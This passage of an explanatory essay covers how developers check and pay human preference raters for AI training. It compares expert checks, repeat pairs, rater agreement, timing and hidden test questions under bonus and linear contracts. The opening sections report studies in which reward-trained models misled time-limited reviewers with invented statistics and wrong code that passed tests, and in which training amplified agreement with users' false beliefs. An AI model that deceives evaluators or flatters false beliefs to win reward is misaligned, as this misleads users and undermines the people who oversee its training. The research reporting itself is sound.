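| Passages, public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The trained model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its incorrect programs were harder to read than before, but they often passed every test the reviewers wrote.

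The reviewers earned $3 for a correct verdict on a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On programs they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds against 540. Even so, with the reward model based on untimed judgements, their overall error rate on passages rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. A bigger bonus for accuracy probably wouldn't have changed much, because they were already trying.

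Hurried labelling can't be the whole cause, since models trained with a reward based on untimed judgements misled people too. Models rewarded for true correctness misled people far less often, which points to flaws in the reward. The experiment kept the same time limits throughout, so it doesn't show how much longer reviewers would have needed to catch the errors.

### How a small tilt becomes flattery

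These were small models from 2023, but later work has explained how the same process can produce flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models that agree with a user's false belief. In its account, training multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.2, and the untrained model agrees with the user 30% of the time. If all agreeing answers score alike and all correcting answers score alike, training raises the rate of agreement to 54% at β = 5 and to 76% at β = 10. The derivation assumes unlimited data, so the effect can't come from having too few labels.

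To see how common such a tilt is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made agreement more frequent on the questions where the reward favoured it, and correction more frequent on the others. Strong training is therefore harmful only where the labels have already tilted the reward the wrong way.

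Length and style follow a similar pattern. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected. Some of that preference is reasonable, because a thorough explanation is often better than a brief one and users sometimes ask for detail (*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025).

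Reward models can turn a slight tendency into a strong one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons sampled from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to differ mainly in one feature, such as jargon, padding or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each pair. Reward models trained on the set ranked the answers differently from the majority of these judges on more than half of the jargon pairs.

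Across the five features studied, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer that had more of the feature, while a strong reward model was more likely to favour it. The people who supplied the original labels may therefore have read carefully and chosen answers with jargon because they were good in other ways. From the labels alone, a reward model can't distinguish answers chosen for their jargon from answers chosen for other reasons.

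Flattery and padding in a trained model don't prove that its raters were careless. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour an answer because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Haste plausibly makes both more likely, since raters can notice a friendly tone in seconds but need minutes to check a fact. But none of these experiments varied how rushed the raters were and then measured flattery in the trained model.

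### Why shared shortcuts are expensive to repair

Subtracting points for length to curb long-winded answers can make a model overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this while training a model with 3 billion parameters. The answers got shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Length, confidence and quality tend to go together in the data, so when longer answers no longer raised the score, training raised it by making the answers more confident.

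Developers can easily miss this, because they usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of existing answers, while the retrained language model writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed only on the fixed set can show whether a bias has gone or moved elsewhere. None of the 30 published repair methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell, though some may work. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that existing fixes for length bias often overcorrect and make the trained model worse.

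Retraining on counterexamples helps somewhat. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the padded or jargon-filled answer was marked as worse, and the reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Applying it requires a reliable detector of such agreement, though, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

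They also think their results support replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI judges. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, AI judges including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time. Newer models may do better. Developers still pay people to undo such habits, as OpenAI does on Project Lily.

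Random clicking looks worse than hurried reading, but it costs less to repair. A rater who chooses without reading adds noise, which a developer can offset with more labels as long as most of the pool is reading. A well-meaning rater who has too little time, and so picks the answer that sounds surer, can do more lasting damage. A tight time allowance that turns careful readers into skimmers can therefore do harm that outweighs the savings in wages.

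## Checking raters whose honest answers differ

A developer that wants to pay for careful reading has to detect it first, but most preference pairs have no right answer to check a label against. Liu and colleagues analyse two other checks. An expert can label some of the same pairs, and the developer counts how often the expert and the rater agree. Or the rater can label some pairs twice, and the developer counts how often the two labels match. Both counts are noisy, so the cost of a check depends mostly on how many labels the developer needs before it can trust the result.

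### Comparing a rater with an expert

In the wool jumper example, 90% of careful raters choose the cold-water answer. If the expert also has a 90% chance of choosing it, a careful rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. On a pair that splits careful people 60 to 40, the careful rater agrees with the expert only 52% of the time, so agreement barely distinguishes the two raters.

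Liu and colleagues measure how useful a pair is for this purpose with

c = 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

where p is the chance that a careful rater picks the first answer and p_e is the chance that the expert does. The jumper pair has c = 0.64 and the 60–40 pair has c = 0.04. If c̄ is the average of c over all the pairs, a rater with care level η agrees with the expert with probability

P(agree) = (1 + c̄η)/2

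The average is close to 1 when the pairs are clear-cut and the expert shares the raters' tastes, but falls towards zero when the pairs are close calls or tastes differ.

The agreement rate depends only on the product of c̄ and η, which is a serious weakness. A rater who agrees with the expert 58% of the time could have a care level of η = 0.8 on pairs with c̄ = 0.2, or could be perfectly careful (η = 1) but have slightly different tastes from the expert, so that c̄ = 0.16. The developer can't tell these cases apart without knowing c̄, which may differ from one rater to the next.

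Low values of c̄ seem realistic. The raters for HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. If everyone involved was careful, that implies c̄ = 0.26. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 paid participants judge pairs from the set, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

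### How many labels the expert has to inspect

Suppose c̄ is 0.2 and the developer wants to tell a perfectly careful rater from one with a care level of 0.8. The first agrees with the expert 60% of the time and the second 58%. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, the number of labels needed is roughly

n = [1.645 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₁ and p₀ are the two agreement rates, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. With 0.60 and 0.58, the two square roots are 0.490 and 0.494, and n comes to about 6,500.

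Liu and colleagues treat 1,000 labels a week as typical, so the rater would need more than six weeks to produce enough labels for the check. Even then, a 5% error rate is not very low. If 100 of 1,000 raters have a care level of 0.8 and the rest are perfectly careful, the check will correctly flag 95 raters and wrongly flag 45.

Catching a rater who never reads is much easier. That rater agrees with the expert 50% of the time instead of 60%, and about 265 labels are enough. An expert check can therefore catch random clicking while being nearly useless for telling good raters from fairly good ones.

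Part of the trouble is that the expert is also just one person with tastes. Liu and colleagues therefore worked out a best case, in which the inspector knows exactly what share of careful people would prefer each answer. Whatever rule the inspector uses, the chance of passing a careless rater and the chance of failing a careful one add up to at least

½ · exp(−n · D)

D measures how different the two raters' labels look on average (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and it is tiny when most pairs are close calls. They calculated this minimum for the four public datasets mentioned earlier. On the three made up mostly of close calls, the inspector would need 100 to 500 labels per rater to reduce the total error to a reasonable level. On the fourth, Skywork, the inspector would need far fewer.

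These figures are minimums, and a real check can need many more labels. If every pair splits careful people 72 to 28, which gives c̄ = 0.2, the formula gives a minimum of about 330 labels for a total error of 10%. The best actual test with the same perfect knowledge needs about 1,100. An inspector who knows only one expert's choices needs the full 6,500.

A panel of experts could come closer to the best case. If the developer uses the majority vote of five experts, the number of pairs to inspect falls to about 2,300, but each pair needs five expert labels, or about 11,500 in all. Using a panel makes sense only if the developer can reuse its answers to check many raters, as it does with hidden test questions.

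Inspecting even a few hundred labels per rater every week is a lot of work. As Liu and colleagues point out, a company that can pay experts to do this could have them label the data instead, though it would still have to check the experts.

Checking only clear-cut pairs takes far fewer labels. If the rater and the expert would each pick the better answer 95% of the time, c̄ is 0.81 and about 190 labels are enough to distinguish a care level of 1 from 0.8. But the result applies only to clear-cut pairs. A rater who reads the easy pairs and guesses on the long or difficult ones would pass, although labels on difficult pairs probably most need checking.

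### Showing the rater the same pair twice

The repeat check, which Liu and colleagues call self-consistency monitoring, needs no expert. The developer slips some pairs into the rater's work a second time. In their model, a rater who isn't reading flips a new coin each time and matches the earlier answer half of the time. A careful rater usually gives the same answer again, but not always, because people change their minds about close calls. Their model gives a careful rater's two answers a 1 − δ/2 chance of matching, where δ stands for honest inconsistency. Overall,

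P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a perfectly careful rater matches 95% of the time and a rater with a care level of 0.8 matches 86% of the time. Under the same rule as before, with a 5% chance of error each way, the developer needs about 110 repeated pairs, or 11% of the rater's weekly output, compared with 6,500 pairs for the expert check. About ten repeats are enough to catch someone who flips a coin every time.

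The repeat check does better here because the gap between the two raters is nine percentage points instead of two, and because match rates near 100% vary less by chance than rates near 60%.

Liu and colleagues also derived how precisely a developer can estimate η itself. For an expert check, the typical error in the worst case can't shrink faster than 1/(|c̄|√n), up to a constant. For a repeat check, the limit is 1/((1 − δ)√n), which is lower whenever 1 − δ is greater than c̄. They argue that this will usually be true of preference data, since someone who is really paying attention should at least agree with themselves.

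### How often careful people agree with themselves

The value of δ is critical, but Liu and colleagues assumed it instead of measuring it. They simulated the repeat check on a computer. For their pay calculations, they set δ at 0.02, then tried values up to 0.20.

A small experiment on real people suggests that δ can be much larger. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If all ten were perfectly careful both times, δ was 0.64. If δ was only 0.1, their average care level was 0.4, which seems unlikely for people judging answers to their own questions.

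When δ is 0.64, the repeat check needs about 1,900 repeated pairs instead of 110. It is still better than the expert check in the earlier example, but the rater would need nearly two weeks just to label the repeats.

The 68% figure comes from 75 comparisons by ten people, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch from a preference to a tie counted as a mismatch. A rater who has to choose one answer or the other would probably match more often.

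In the same experiment, participants preferred an answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but 58.6% of the time when they had called it only slightly better. Liu and colleagues count it as an advantage of the repeat check that its performance depends on δ and not on how close the pairs are. But if people are less consistent on close pairs, δ also depends on closeness. The repeat check then loses some of that advantage on close pairs, where the developer needs it most, and more data wouldn't restore it.

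People seem to agree with themselves more than with others, as the method requires. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence in texts and later labelled some of the texts again. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It averaged 0.44 between a person's earlier and later labels and about 0.32 between different people. If preference labels behaved similarly, a repeat check would need very roughly half as many items as a comparison with another person. That would be a useful reduction, but much smaller than the drop from 6,500 to 110.

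The study also points out that raters who always agreed with their earlier labels would not be learning. Raters who understand the instructions better after a month should contradict some of their early labels, and a repeat check would count that against them.

### Raters who match without reading

A rater who always picks the longer answer makes the same choice every time a pair appears, so this rater's match rate is 100%, higher than the careful rater's 95%. The repeat check assumes that careless labels are independent coin flips, which is false for raters who use shortcuts like this one.

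If δ is 0.1, a rater who reads half of the pairs properly and picks the longer answer in the rest matches 97.5% of the time, and reading fewer pairs would raise that figure. A developer that rewarded consistency alone would therefore encourage raters to take shortcuts, and shortcuts that raters share do more lasting damage to a reward model than random clicks.

Changing how a pair appears the second time can expose some shortcuts. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two answers were, then repeated some pairs after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. If a developer does this with preference pairs, a rater who always clicks on the left will contradict their earlier choice on every repeated pair. Reversing the order won't expose a rater who always picks the longer answer, because the same answer is still longer. A developer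 could pad the shorter answer before showing the pair again, but an honest rater might then reasonably change their mind too.

Memory can also make a rater look consistent. Someone who recognises the jumper question and remembers clicking on the first answer can click on it again without reading anything. If they read it properly the first time, the match is still evidence of that care, but it doesn't show that they would reach the same judgement twice. If the first click was random, the match is misleading.

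Wu's experiment suggests that raters often remember their choices poorly. After some comparisons, the next page showed participants the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 reported none of the four swaps they saw. Some may have noticed and not bothered to object, and some of the written reasons fit the original choice better. Still, if people can't say which answer they picked a moment ago, they are unlikely to remember it after a few days and hundreds of other pairs.

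That is good news about memory, but it also makes a high δ more plausible. People who will defend either answer may have had only a weak preference, so their labels may vary from day to day however carefully they read.

### Agreement between raters

Developers that already buy several labels for each pair can compare raters with one another at no extra cost, but another rater's labels are a noisier standard than a careful expert's. If the other rater's care level is 0.8 and everything else stays as in the first example, the number of shared pairs needed to distinguish a care level of 1 from 0.8 rises from 6,500 to about 10,300.

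Checking raters by how often they agree with each other works well when most items have an obvious answer. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight crowdworkers labelled each online post as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement in the early batches was lower than expected, and the researchers found several very active workers who were labelling without reading. These workers had passed the platform's filters, which required a 98% approval rate and at least 1,000 completed tasks. The researchers then scored each worker by how often that worker agreed with the majority of the other seven. Most posts were "neither", so random answers stood out, but a worker who answered "neither" every time would have scored rather well.

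Low agreement has more innocent explanations in preference data. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers. One of them agreed with the rest less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), and the researchers excluded that person. The remaining five still had an α of only 0.47. In 63% of the pairs they disagreed on, one person had called a tie where another had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when to call a tie, which clearer instructions might settle. The agreement figures don't show whether the sixth person was careless or just had different tastes.

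High agreement can also be misleading. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that an AI judge checked against human labels appears to agree with people when it repeats their errors, which limits every test that uses human labels as its standard. Raters who share a shortcut can likewise agree on wrong answers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) adds that agreement can overstate quality when several people have seen the same AI suggestion before answering.

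How much raters agree can depend heavily on their working conditions. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further options for unclear cases, and recorded the time of every label. They measured agreement with kappa, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last.

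The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time share a similar frame of mind, while labels given weeks apart come from people whose standards have drifted. But the raters may also have discussed their answers. Three people can hardly stay within a minute of one another over 901 tweets unless they are working in step, perhaps in the same room. The software hid their labels from each other, but it couldn't stop them talking. The tweets had no independently known right answers, so a kappa of 0.98 might reflect excellent work or just discussion among the raters.

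### Time on task

The time a rater spends is the easiest signal to collect, since the labelling software records it anyway. However, most of the recent evidence shows little or no connection between spending longer and reading more carefully.

The best way to test whether time spent predicts accuracy is to use tasks with known right answers, as Beck and colleagues did. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check suggested figures against tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. A worker's total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table, whether they got it right or wrong.

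In their statistical model, however, slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors. The model divided workers into four groups by total time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitude to AI. The two results don't have to conflict, because a few people who leave the page open can hide a link in a simple correlation, while sorting workers into groups limits the influence of those extreme times. Even so, a link this hard to detect is too weak to use for judging an individual worker.

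*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found no reliable link between the total time people took and the quality of their work on 15 text-coding tasks, once it compared people doing the same task. It attributes this to quality depending more on the text and the coding rule than on the person. In the Setswana study, the typical gap between one label and the next fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. Most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply later, when speed had levelled off.

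Time is a poor guide partly because people are fast or slow for different reasons. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of texts, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest was an English major who read professionally and worked at a steady pace. The researchers kept this person's labels after finding that removing them barely changed the results. A fixed minimum time could have excluded one of the better-qualified raters.

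The timing log in the earlier example was therefore probably more informative than a real one would be. A log is more useful for identifying choices made too quickly. At 300 words a minute, two 300-word answers take about two minutes to read, so a rater who chooses between them in five seconds can't have read both. But a rater who takes two minutes may have been reading or doing something else.

The order of a rater's labels may be a better sign of inattention than the rater's speed. In the Setswana study, two of the three students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, especially in the later batches, where agreement was falling. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign that the two had begun labelling on autopilot. A developer can look for such runs without knowing the right answers, although a run can also occur because similar items came up together. In preference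 work, the developer can shuffle which answer appears on the left, so that the content is unlikely to explain a long run of clicks on the same side.

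## A bonus for passing hidden test questions

A developer can avoid much of the trouble with expert and repeat checks by hiding test questions with known answers among a rater's ordinary work. It then has to decide how pay should depend on the rater's score on them. Liu and colleagues analyse the most familiar scheme, a bonus for passing, in their paper on golden questions.

The developer mixes n test questions into the batch and estimates the rater's care level as the value of η that would make the rater's answers to them most probable. If the estimate reaches a threshold set in advance, the rater gets the bonus on top of base pay.

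Suppose anyone who reads a test question properly gets it right, and anyone who guesses gets it right half the time. A rater with care level η then answers a share (1 + η)/2 of the questions correctly, so the estimate of η is twice the share of right answers, minus one. A rater with 86 right answers out of 100 has an estimated care level of 0.72.

### Why raters ease off towards the bar

If a rater's care never changed, adding test questions would quickly make the bonus almost risk-free. Suppose a rater with a care level of 0.81 gets about 90% of test questions right and needs 86% to earn the bonus. This rater fails by bad luck about one time in twenty with 100 questions, and less than once in 10,000 times with 1,000. The chance of failing shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

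But a rater who is nearly certain to pass can save effort by reading less. Suppose the bonus is $5 and a care level of η costs the rater 6.25η² dollars of effort per batch, so each further bit of care costs more than the last. The table shows the care level that earns this rater the most, net of effort costs, when the bar stays at 86%.

| Test questions | Right answers needed | Care level the rater chooses | Chance of failing |
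|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 0.81 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 860 | 0.76 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 8,600 | 0.74 | 0.4% |

If the pass mark stays at 86%, adding test questions makes this rater less careful. That score corresponds to a care level of 0.72, and a more precise test lets the rater safely drop closer to that level. To keep care at 0.81 with 10,000 questions, the developer has to raise the pass mark to about 89.6%. The rater then fails 0.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% with 100 questions, which is an improvement but a much smaller one than an exponential decline would give.

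The rate follows from how the rater decides how much care to take. A little extra care affects the bonus only if the rater would otherwise have fallen one right answer short. Any of the n questions could supply that answer, so the value of extra care is proportional to the bonus, times n, times the chance of being one answer short. The rater adds care until this value equals the burden of a little more effort. That burden doesn't depend on n, so the chance of being one answer short must be proportional to 1/n.

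Scores further below the bar are even less likely, and only about √(n/log n) of them are likely enough to matter. Multiplying that number by 1/n gives a chance of failing proportional to 1/√(n log n).

Liu and colleagues proved that this rate holds for a wide range of tests, and that in the worst case no bonus contract that gets the same care from the rater can improve on it. The gap between the developer's payoff and the first-best payoff shrinks at the same rate. For a rater who dislikes risk, this gap is roughly proportional to the variance of the pay. When the bonus is fixed, that variance depends on how often a careful rater fails the test.

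### Paying for every right answer

The developer could instead pay a fixed amount for each right answer. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues proved that the shortfall under this linear contract shrinks as 1/n, and that no contract can make it shrink faster when raters can choose any level of care.

For the rater in the example, suppose the linear part of the pay is $20 times the share of test questions answered correctly. Each right answer then pays 20 cents if there are 100 questions and a fifth of a cent if there are 10,000. In both cases, raising care by 0.01 adds 10 cents to expected pay. At a care level of 0.8, that increase also costs 10 cents of effort, so the rater chooses 0.8 however many questions there are. The linear contract has no passing bar for the rater's care to move towards, and adding questions only reduces the effect of luck on pay.

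Increasing the number of test questions from 100 to 10,000 divides the shortfall by 100 under the linear contract and by about 14 under the bonus contract, since √(10,000 × log 10,000) is about 14 times √(100 × log 100). The standard deviation of the example rater's pay falls from $0.60 to $0.06 under the linear contract. Under the bonus contract, it falls from $1.14 to $0.32 if the developer raises the bar to keep care at 0.81.

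### How much the difference is worth

These rates describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, but not how large it is to begin with. Liu and colleagues point out that their result doesn't show the linear contract is best at any particular n. In their numerical example, the shortfall under the linear contract is about 0.0123/n. With 100 checked items, that is about 0.04% of the developer's first-best payoff, so more checking would gain the developer almost nothing.

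The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how much the rater dislikes risk. For a risk-neutral rater it is zero, even with a single test question, if the developer can set pay at any level, even below zero. A rater with the square-root utility function used earlier and average pay of about $9 a batch needs roughly 4 cents of extra pay to accept the risk in the 100-question bonus contract, and 1 cent for the linear contract. Even if the rater were ten times as averse to risk, the developer would save only about 25 cents a batch by switching to the linear contract.

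Test questions also cost money, because the developer pays for answers it already has. For a rater who labels 1,000 items a week, 100 test questions take up a tenth of a week's paid work, and 10,000 would take ten weeks, with no time for ordinary labels. The 14-fold and 100-fold improvements help explain how the two contracts differ, but few developers could achieve them with a single rater.

The quality of each check also matters, because these formulas always multiply n by the Fisher information, a measure of how much one checked item reveals about care. At a target care level of 0.8, a test question that careful raters always get right is about 68 times as informative as an ordinary pair checked against an expert with c̄ = 0.2, as in the earlier example. Switching to such questions divides the shortfall by about 68 under the linear contract but only by about 8 under the bonus contract,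 where the shortfall depends on the square root of the information.

A floor on pay can matter more than any of this. If a rater's outside option is worth $5 and the effort of working at a care level of 0.8 costs $4, the first-best wage is $9. But a rater who gets 20 cents for every right answer will earn $18 on average for 90 right answers. Much of that money rewards answers that anyone could get by guessing. The developer can instead pay 20 cents for each right answer after the 45th, which lowers average pay to $9 without fining anyone.

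Pay under this contract is flat at first and then rises in a straight line. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, found that when pay has a floor, contracts that have this shape or are linear throughout are exactly optimal for agents with logarithmic utility. Their result covers several kinds of performance measure, including a count of right answers.

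### When the developer misjudges the cost of care

Liu and colleagues say an advantage of the bonus is that a bar gives the developer clearer control over how careful the rater will be. This is partly true in the example. Suppose care costs the rater 10% more than the developer thinks. With 100 questions and a bar of 86, the rater still chooses a care level of about 0.80, because dropping much lower would put the bonus at risk. Under the linear contract, care falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

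If care costs the rater 20% more than expected, the linear contract still produces a care level of 0.67. Under the bonus contract, the effort needed would cost the rater about $4.80, more than the expected bonus of $4.65, so the rater does better by clicking at random. The developer could prevent this with a larger bonus, but only if it knew one was needed. In a varied group of raters, a bonus contract may therefore lead some to stay just above the passing mark and others not to try at all, while a linear contract produces a wider spread of moderate care.

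A developer that cannot estimate these costs well might prefer the linear contract more for that reason than for its faster rate, though a single pass mark is easier to explain.

### When care comes in a few steps

An earlier paper, *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023), found that bonuses do much better than linear contracts when agents choose from a short list of actions, such as working or shirking. It proved that the shortfall under the best bonus contract shrinks exponentially with the amount of data, n, which is as fast as under any contract. Under linear contracts, the shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/n.

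In the worked example, the employer sees n noisy measurements that average 1 if the agent works and 0 if the agent shirks, with a standard deviation of 1. If the employer could see the agent's choice, it would have to pay 16.1. With 10 measurements, the linear contract costs 1.30 more than that and the bonus contract at most 0.58 more. With 20, the linear contract costs 0.65 more and the bonus contract at most 0.004 more. The linear contract costs less than the bonus contract only when there are very few measurements.

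These bonus contracts need a lenient bar, only slightly above the score an agent would get by shirking. With 20 measurements, an agent who works fails 1.3% of the time if the bar is 0.5, and about 0.003% of the time if it is 0.1. A shirking agent passes the lower bar about a third of the time, but a somewhat larger bonus makes up for that. When data are plentiful, most of the remaining waste comes from agents who did the work but failed.

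If the employer cannot set pay after a failed test low enough that shirking is worse than refusing the job, a lenient bar gives agents too much rent. In that case, Frick and colleagues put the bar where the two kinds of error shrink equally fast, which is 0.5 in this example. The shortfall still shrinks exponentially, but the employer needs roughly four times as many measurements for the same improvement.

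A low pass mark can let raters earn the bonus with little care if they can choose any level of care. Requiring 60 right answers out of 100 would work if raters could only read carefully or click at random, because a rater with a care level of 0.8 would almost always pass, while a random clicker would pass about 3% of the time. But the rater in the earlier example, offered the same $5 bonus, would lower their care level to about 0.36 and still pass 96% of the time.

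Frick and colleagues noted that their exponential rate would disappear if effort were continuous, but left that case open. Liu and colleagues analyzed it and showed how the two results are related. If raters could change their care only in steps of 0.05, a one-step drop would lower their scores enough for a large test to detect. As the steps get smaller, a test needs more questions to detect a one-step drop, and the exponential rate disappears when effort is continuous.

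Which model suits raters probably depends on the decision they face. A rater deciding whether to run a script that clicks for them has two options, while one deciding how many of 1,000 pairs to skim has about a thousand. A bonus with a low passing score is a cheap way to deter scripts, but it does little to reduce skimming.

All of these results also assume that the developer fixes the number of checks in advance. *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) lets the principal buy signals one at a time, at a constant price, and stop at any point. The best plan is to keep buying until the evidence is either good enough or bad enough, and the best contract then has two wages. There is therefore a stronger case for a single bonus if the developer can check a few more of a rater's labels whenever the evidence is unclear than if it always grades the same 100 questions.

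### Choosing the test questions

Liu and colleagues conclude from their model that a test question should have a nearly certain answer, since otherwise a wrong answer may only show that the rater has different tastes. It should also look like the ordinary items, or raters will read the test questions carefully and skip the rest. The researchers suggest using from a few tens to about a hundred test questions.

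To find suitable questions cheaply, they have a reward model predict how likely people are to prefer one answer in each pair. They score the pair's certainty as

certainty = 2 × |predicted probability − 1/2|

A pair scores 0 if the model predicts that people would split evenly between the two options, and 1 if it predicts that everyone would choose the same one. The developer takes the highest-scoring pairs and can then ask human experts to remove any bad ones.

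They tested the idea on six preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time among the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Two other reward models gave similar results. However, the labels in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than human raters.

A match rate slightly above 90% also leaves room for mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a perfectly careful rater scores 95% and appears to have a care level of 0.9. The expert review therefore matters more than it might seem, especially when a bonus depends on the score.

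The two rules can conflict. If most pairs in a dataset are close calls, a rater may suspect that a pair with an obvious answer is a test, even though it has the same format as the others. Raters can also learn to recognise test questions that a developer reuses.

### The experiment with 90 raters

Liu and colleagues tried out their test questions on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. They asked 90 raters to choose the safer of two chatbot answers to each of nine requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border or how to cyberbully a classmate anonymously. Two of the nine were test questions. The bonus was half the size of the base payment, and raters got it only if they answered both correctly.

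For 45 of the raters, the test questions were the two pairs for which the reward model's predictions were most confident. The other 45 saw the same pairs, but each request included an added sentence identifying it as an attention check and stating which response to select to get the bonus. Survey researchers often use instructions like this, but anyone who reads one can tell it is a test.

The researchers then compared accuracy on the seven ordinary items.

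| Type of test question | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labelled as an attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

If careful readers always get these items right, the accuracies in the first row correspond to care levels of 0.84 and 0.62. By the earlier rule that a label's worth grows with the square of care, labels from raters who passed are worth about 1.8 times as much as labels from those who failed, so even two questions would be useful for sorting raters.

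The sorting is rough, however. A rater with a care level of 0.62 answers both test questions correctly about two times in three, and someone who clicks at random does so one time in four. The 11-point gap is also less than one extra right answer in seven questions.

Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden test questions sort raters better than labelled ones, but that comparison is weak. The two gaps differ by about four percentage points. With 45 raters in each condition and seven ordinary items per rater, chance alone would typically produce a difference of five points or more.

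In a labelled question about using social media to hurt a former partner, the added sentence told raters to select the harmful response, while the general instructions told them to select the safer one. Some raters who failed may have read carefully and followed the general instructions.

### Did the bonus make anyone more careful?

The experiment can't settle this, because every rater could earn the bonus. Careful readers will tend to do well on both the test questions and the ordinary ones, whatever their pay, so the gap would appear even if the bonus had no effect. Liu and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that hidden questions influence behaviour more strongly, but it could equally mean that such questions are better at identifying raters who were already careful.

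To measure the effect of the bonus, a researcher would have to offer it to a random half of the raters and compare the average accuracy of the two halves, including raters who failed the test. To test the theorem, the researcher would also need to vary the number of test questions and see whether raters reduce their effort towards the minimum needed to pass. The Prolific experiment used only two test questions and had no second contract for comparison, so it did not test the 1/√(n log n) rate.

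Sorting is valuable in itself if the developer can discount the labels of raters who fail, or stop giving them work. But a developer that used test questions only to decide whom to keep would get the same information without paying a bonus.

### Agreeing with the model

Using a reward model to select test questions might also favour raters whose judgements match those of existing models. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models can overvalue length or jargon, so a model may be highly confident about a pair for a bad reason. If such a pair becomes a test question, the bonus goes to raters who share the model's bias rather than to careful raters who disagree with it. Over time, the developer would keep more raters with that bias and train its next reward model on their labels.

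The Prolific results can't rule this out. A reward model also screened the seven ordinary items, keeping only those where it gave a probability above 0.9 to the answer people originally chose. Accuracy on these items therefore partly measures agreement with a model too.

The danger was probably small in this experiment, since most people can see that advice on smuggling weapons is less safe than advice against it. It would be greater in judgements of style or helpfulness. A developer can reduce it by choosing test questions on which common shortcuts fail. If the shorter answer is better in half of the test questions, a rater who always picks the longer one scores 50%, the same as someone clicking at random. These questions would still not catch a rater who copies a good chatbot's choices. Catching that rater takes a different check, such as planting errors in the AI's suggestions.

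### From easy questions to hard ones

The same screening removed hard items from the experiment, so the results show only that people who do well on two easy questions also do well on seven other fairly easy ones. Some people are probably more conscientious than others on everything, and their results on easy questions would also indicate how carefully they handle hard ones. But bonuses reward care only where the developer measures it. As with expert checks limited to clear-cut pairs, a rater could pass by reading only the items that look easy. If a fifth of the pairs look easy, that rater's true care level is 0.2.

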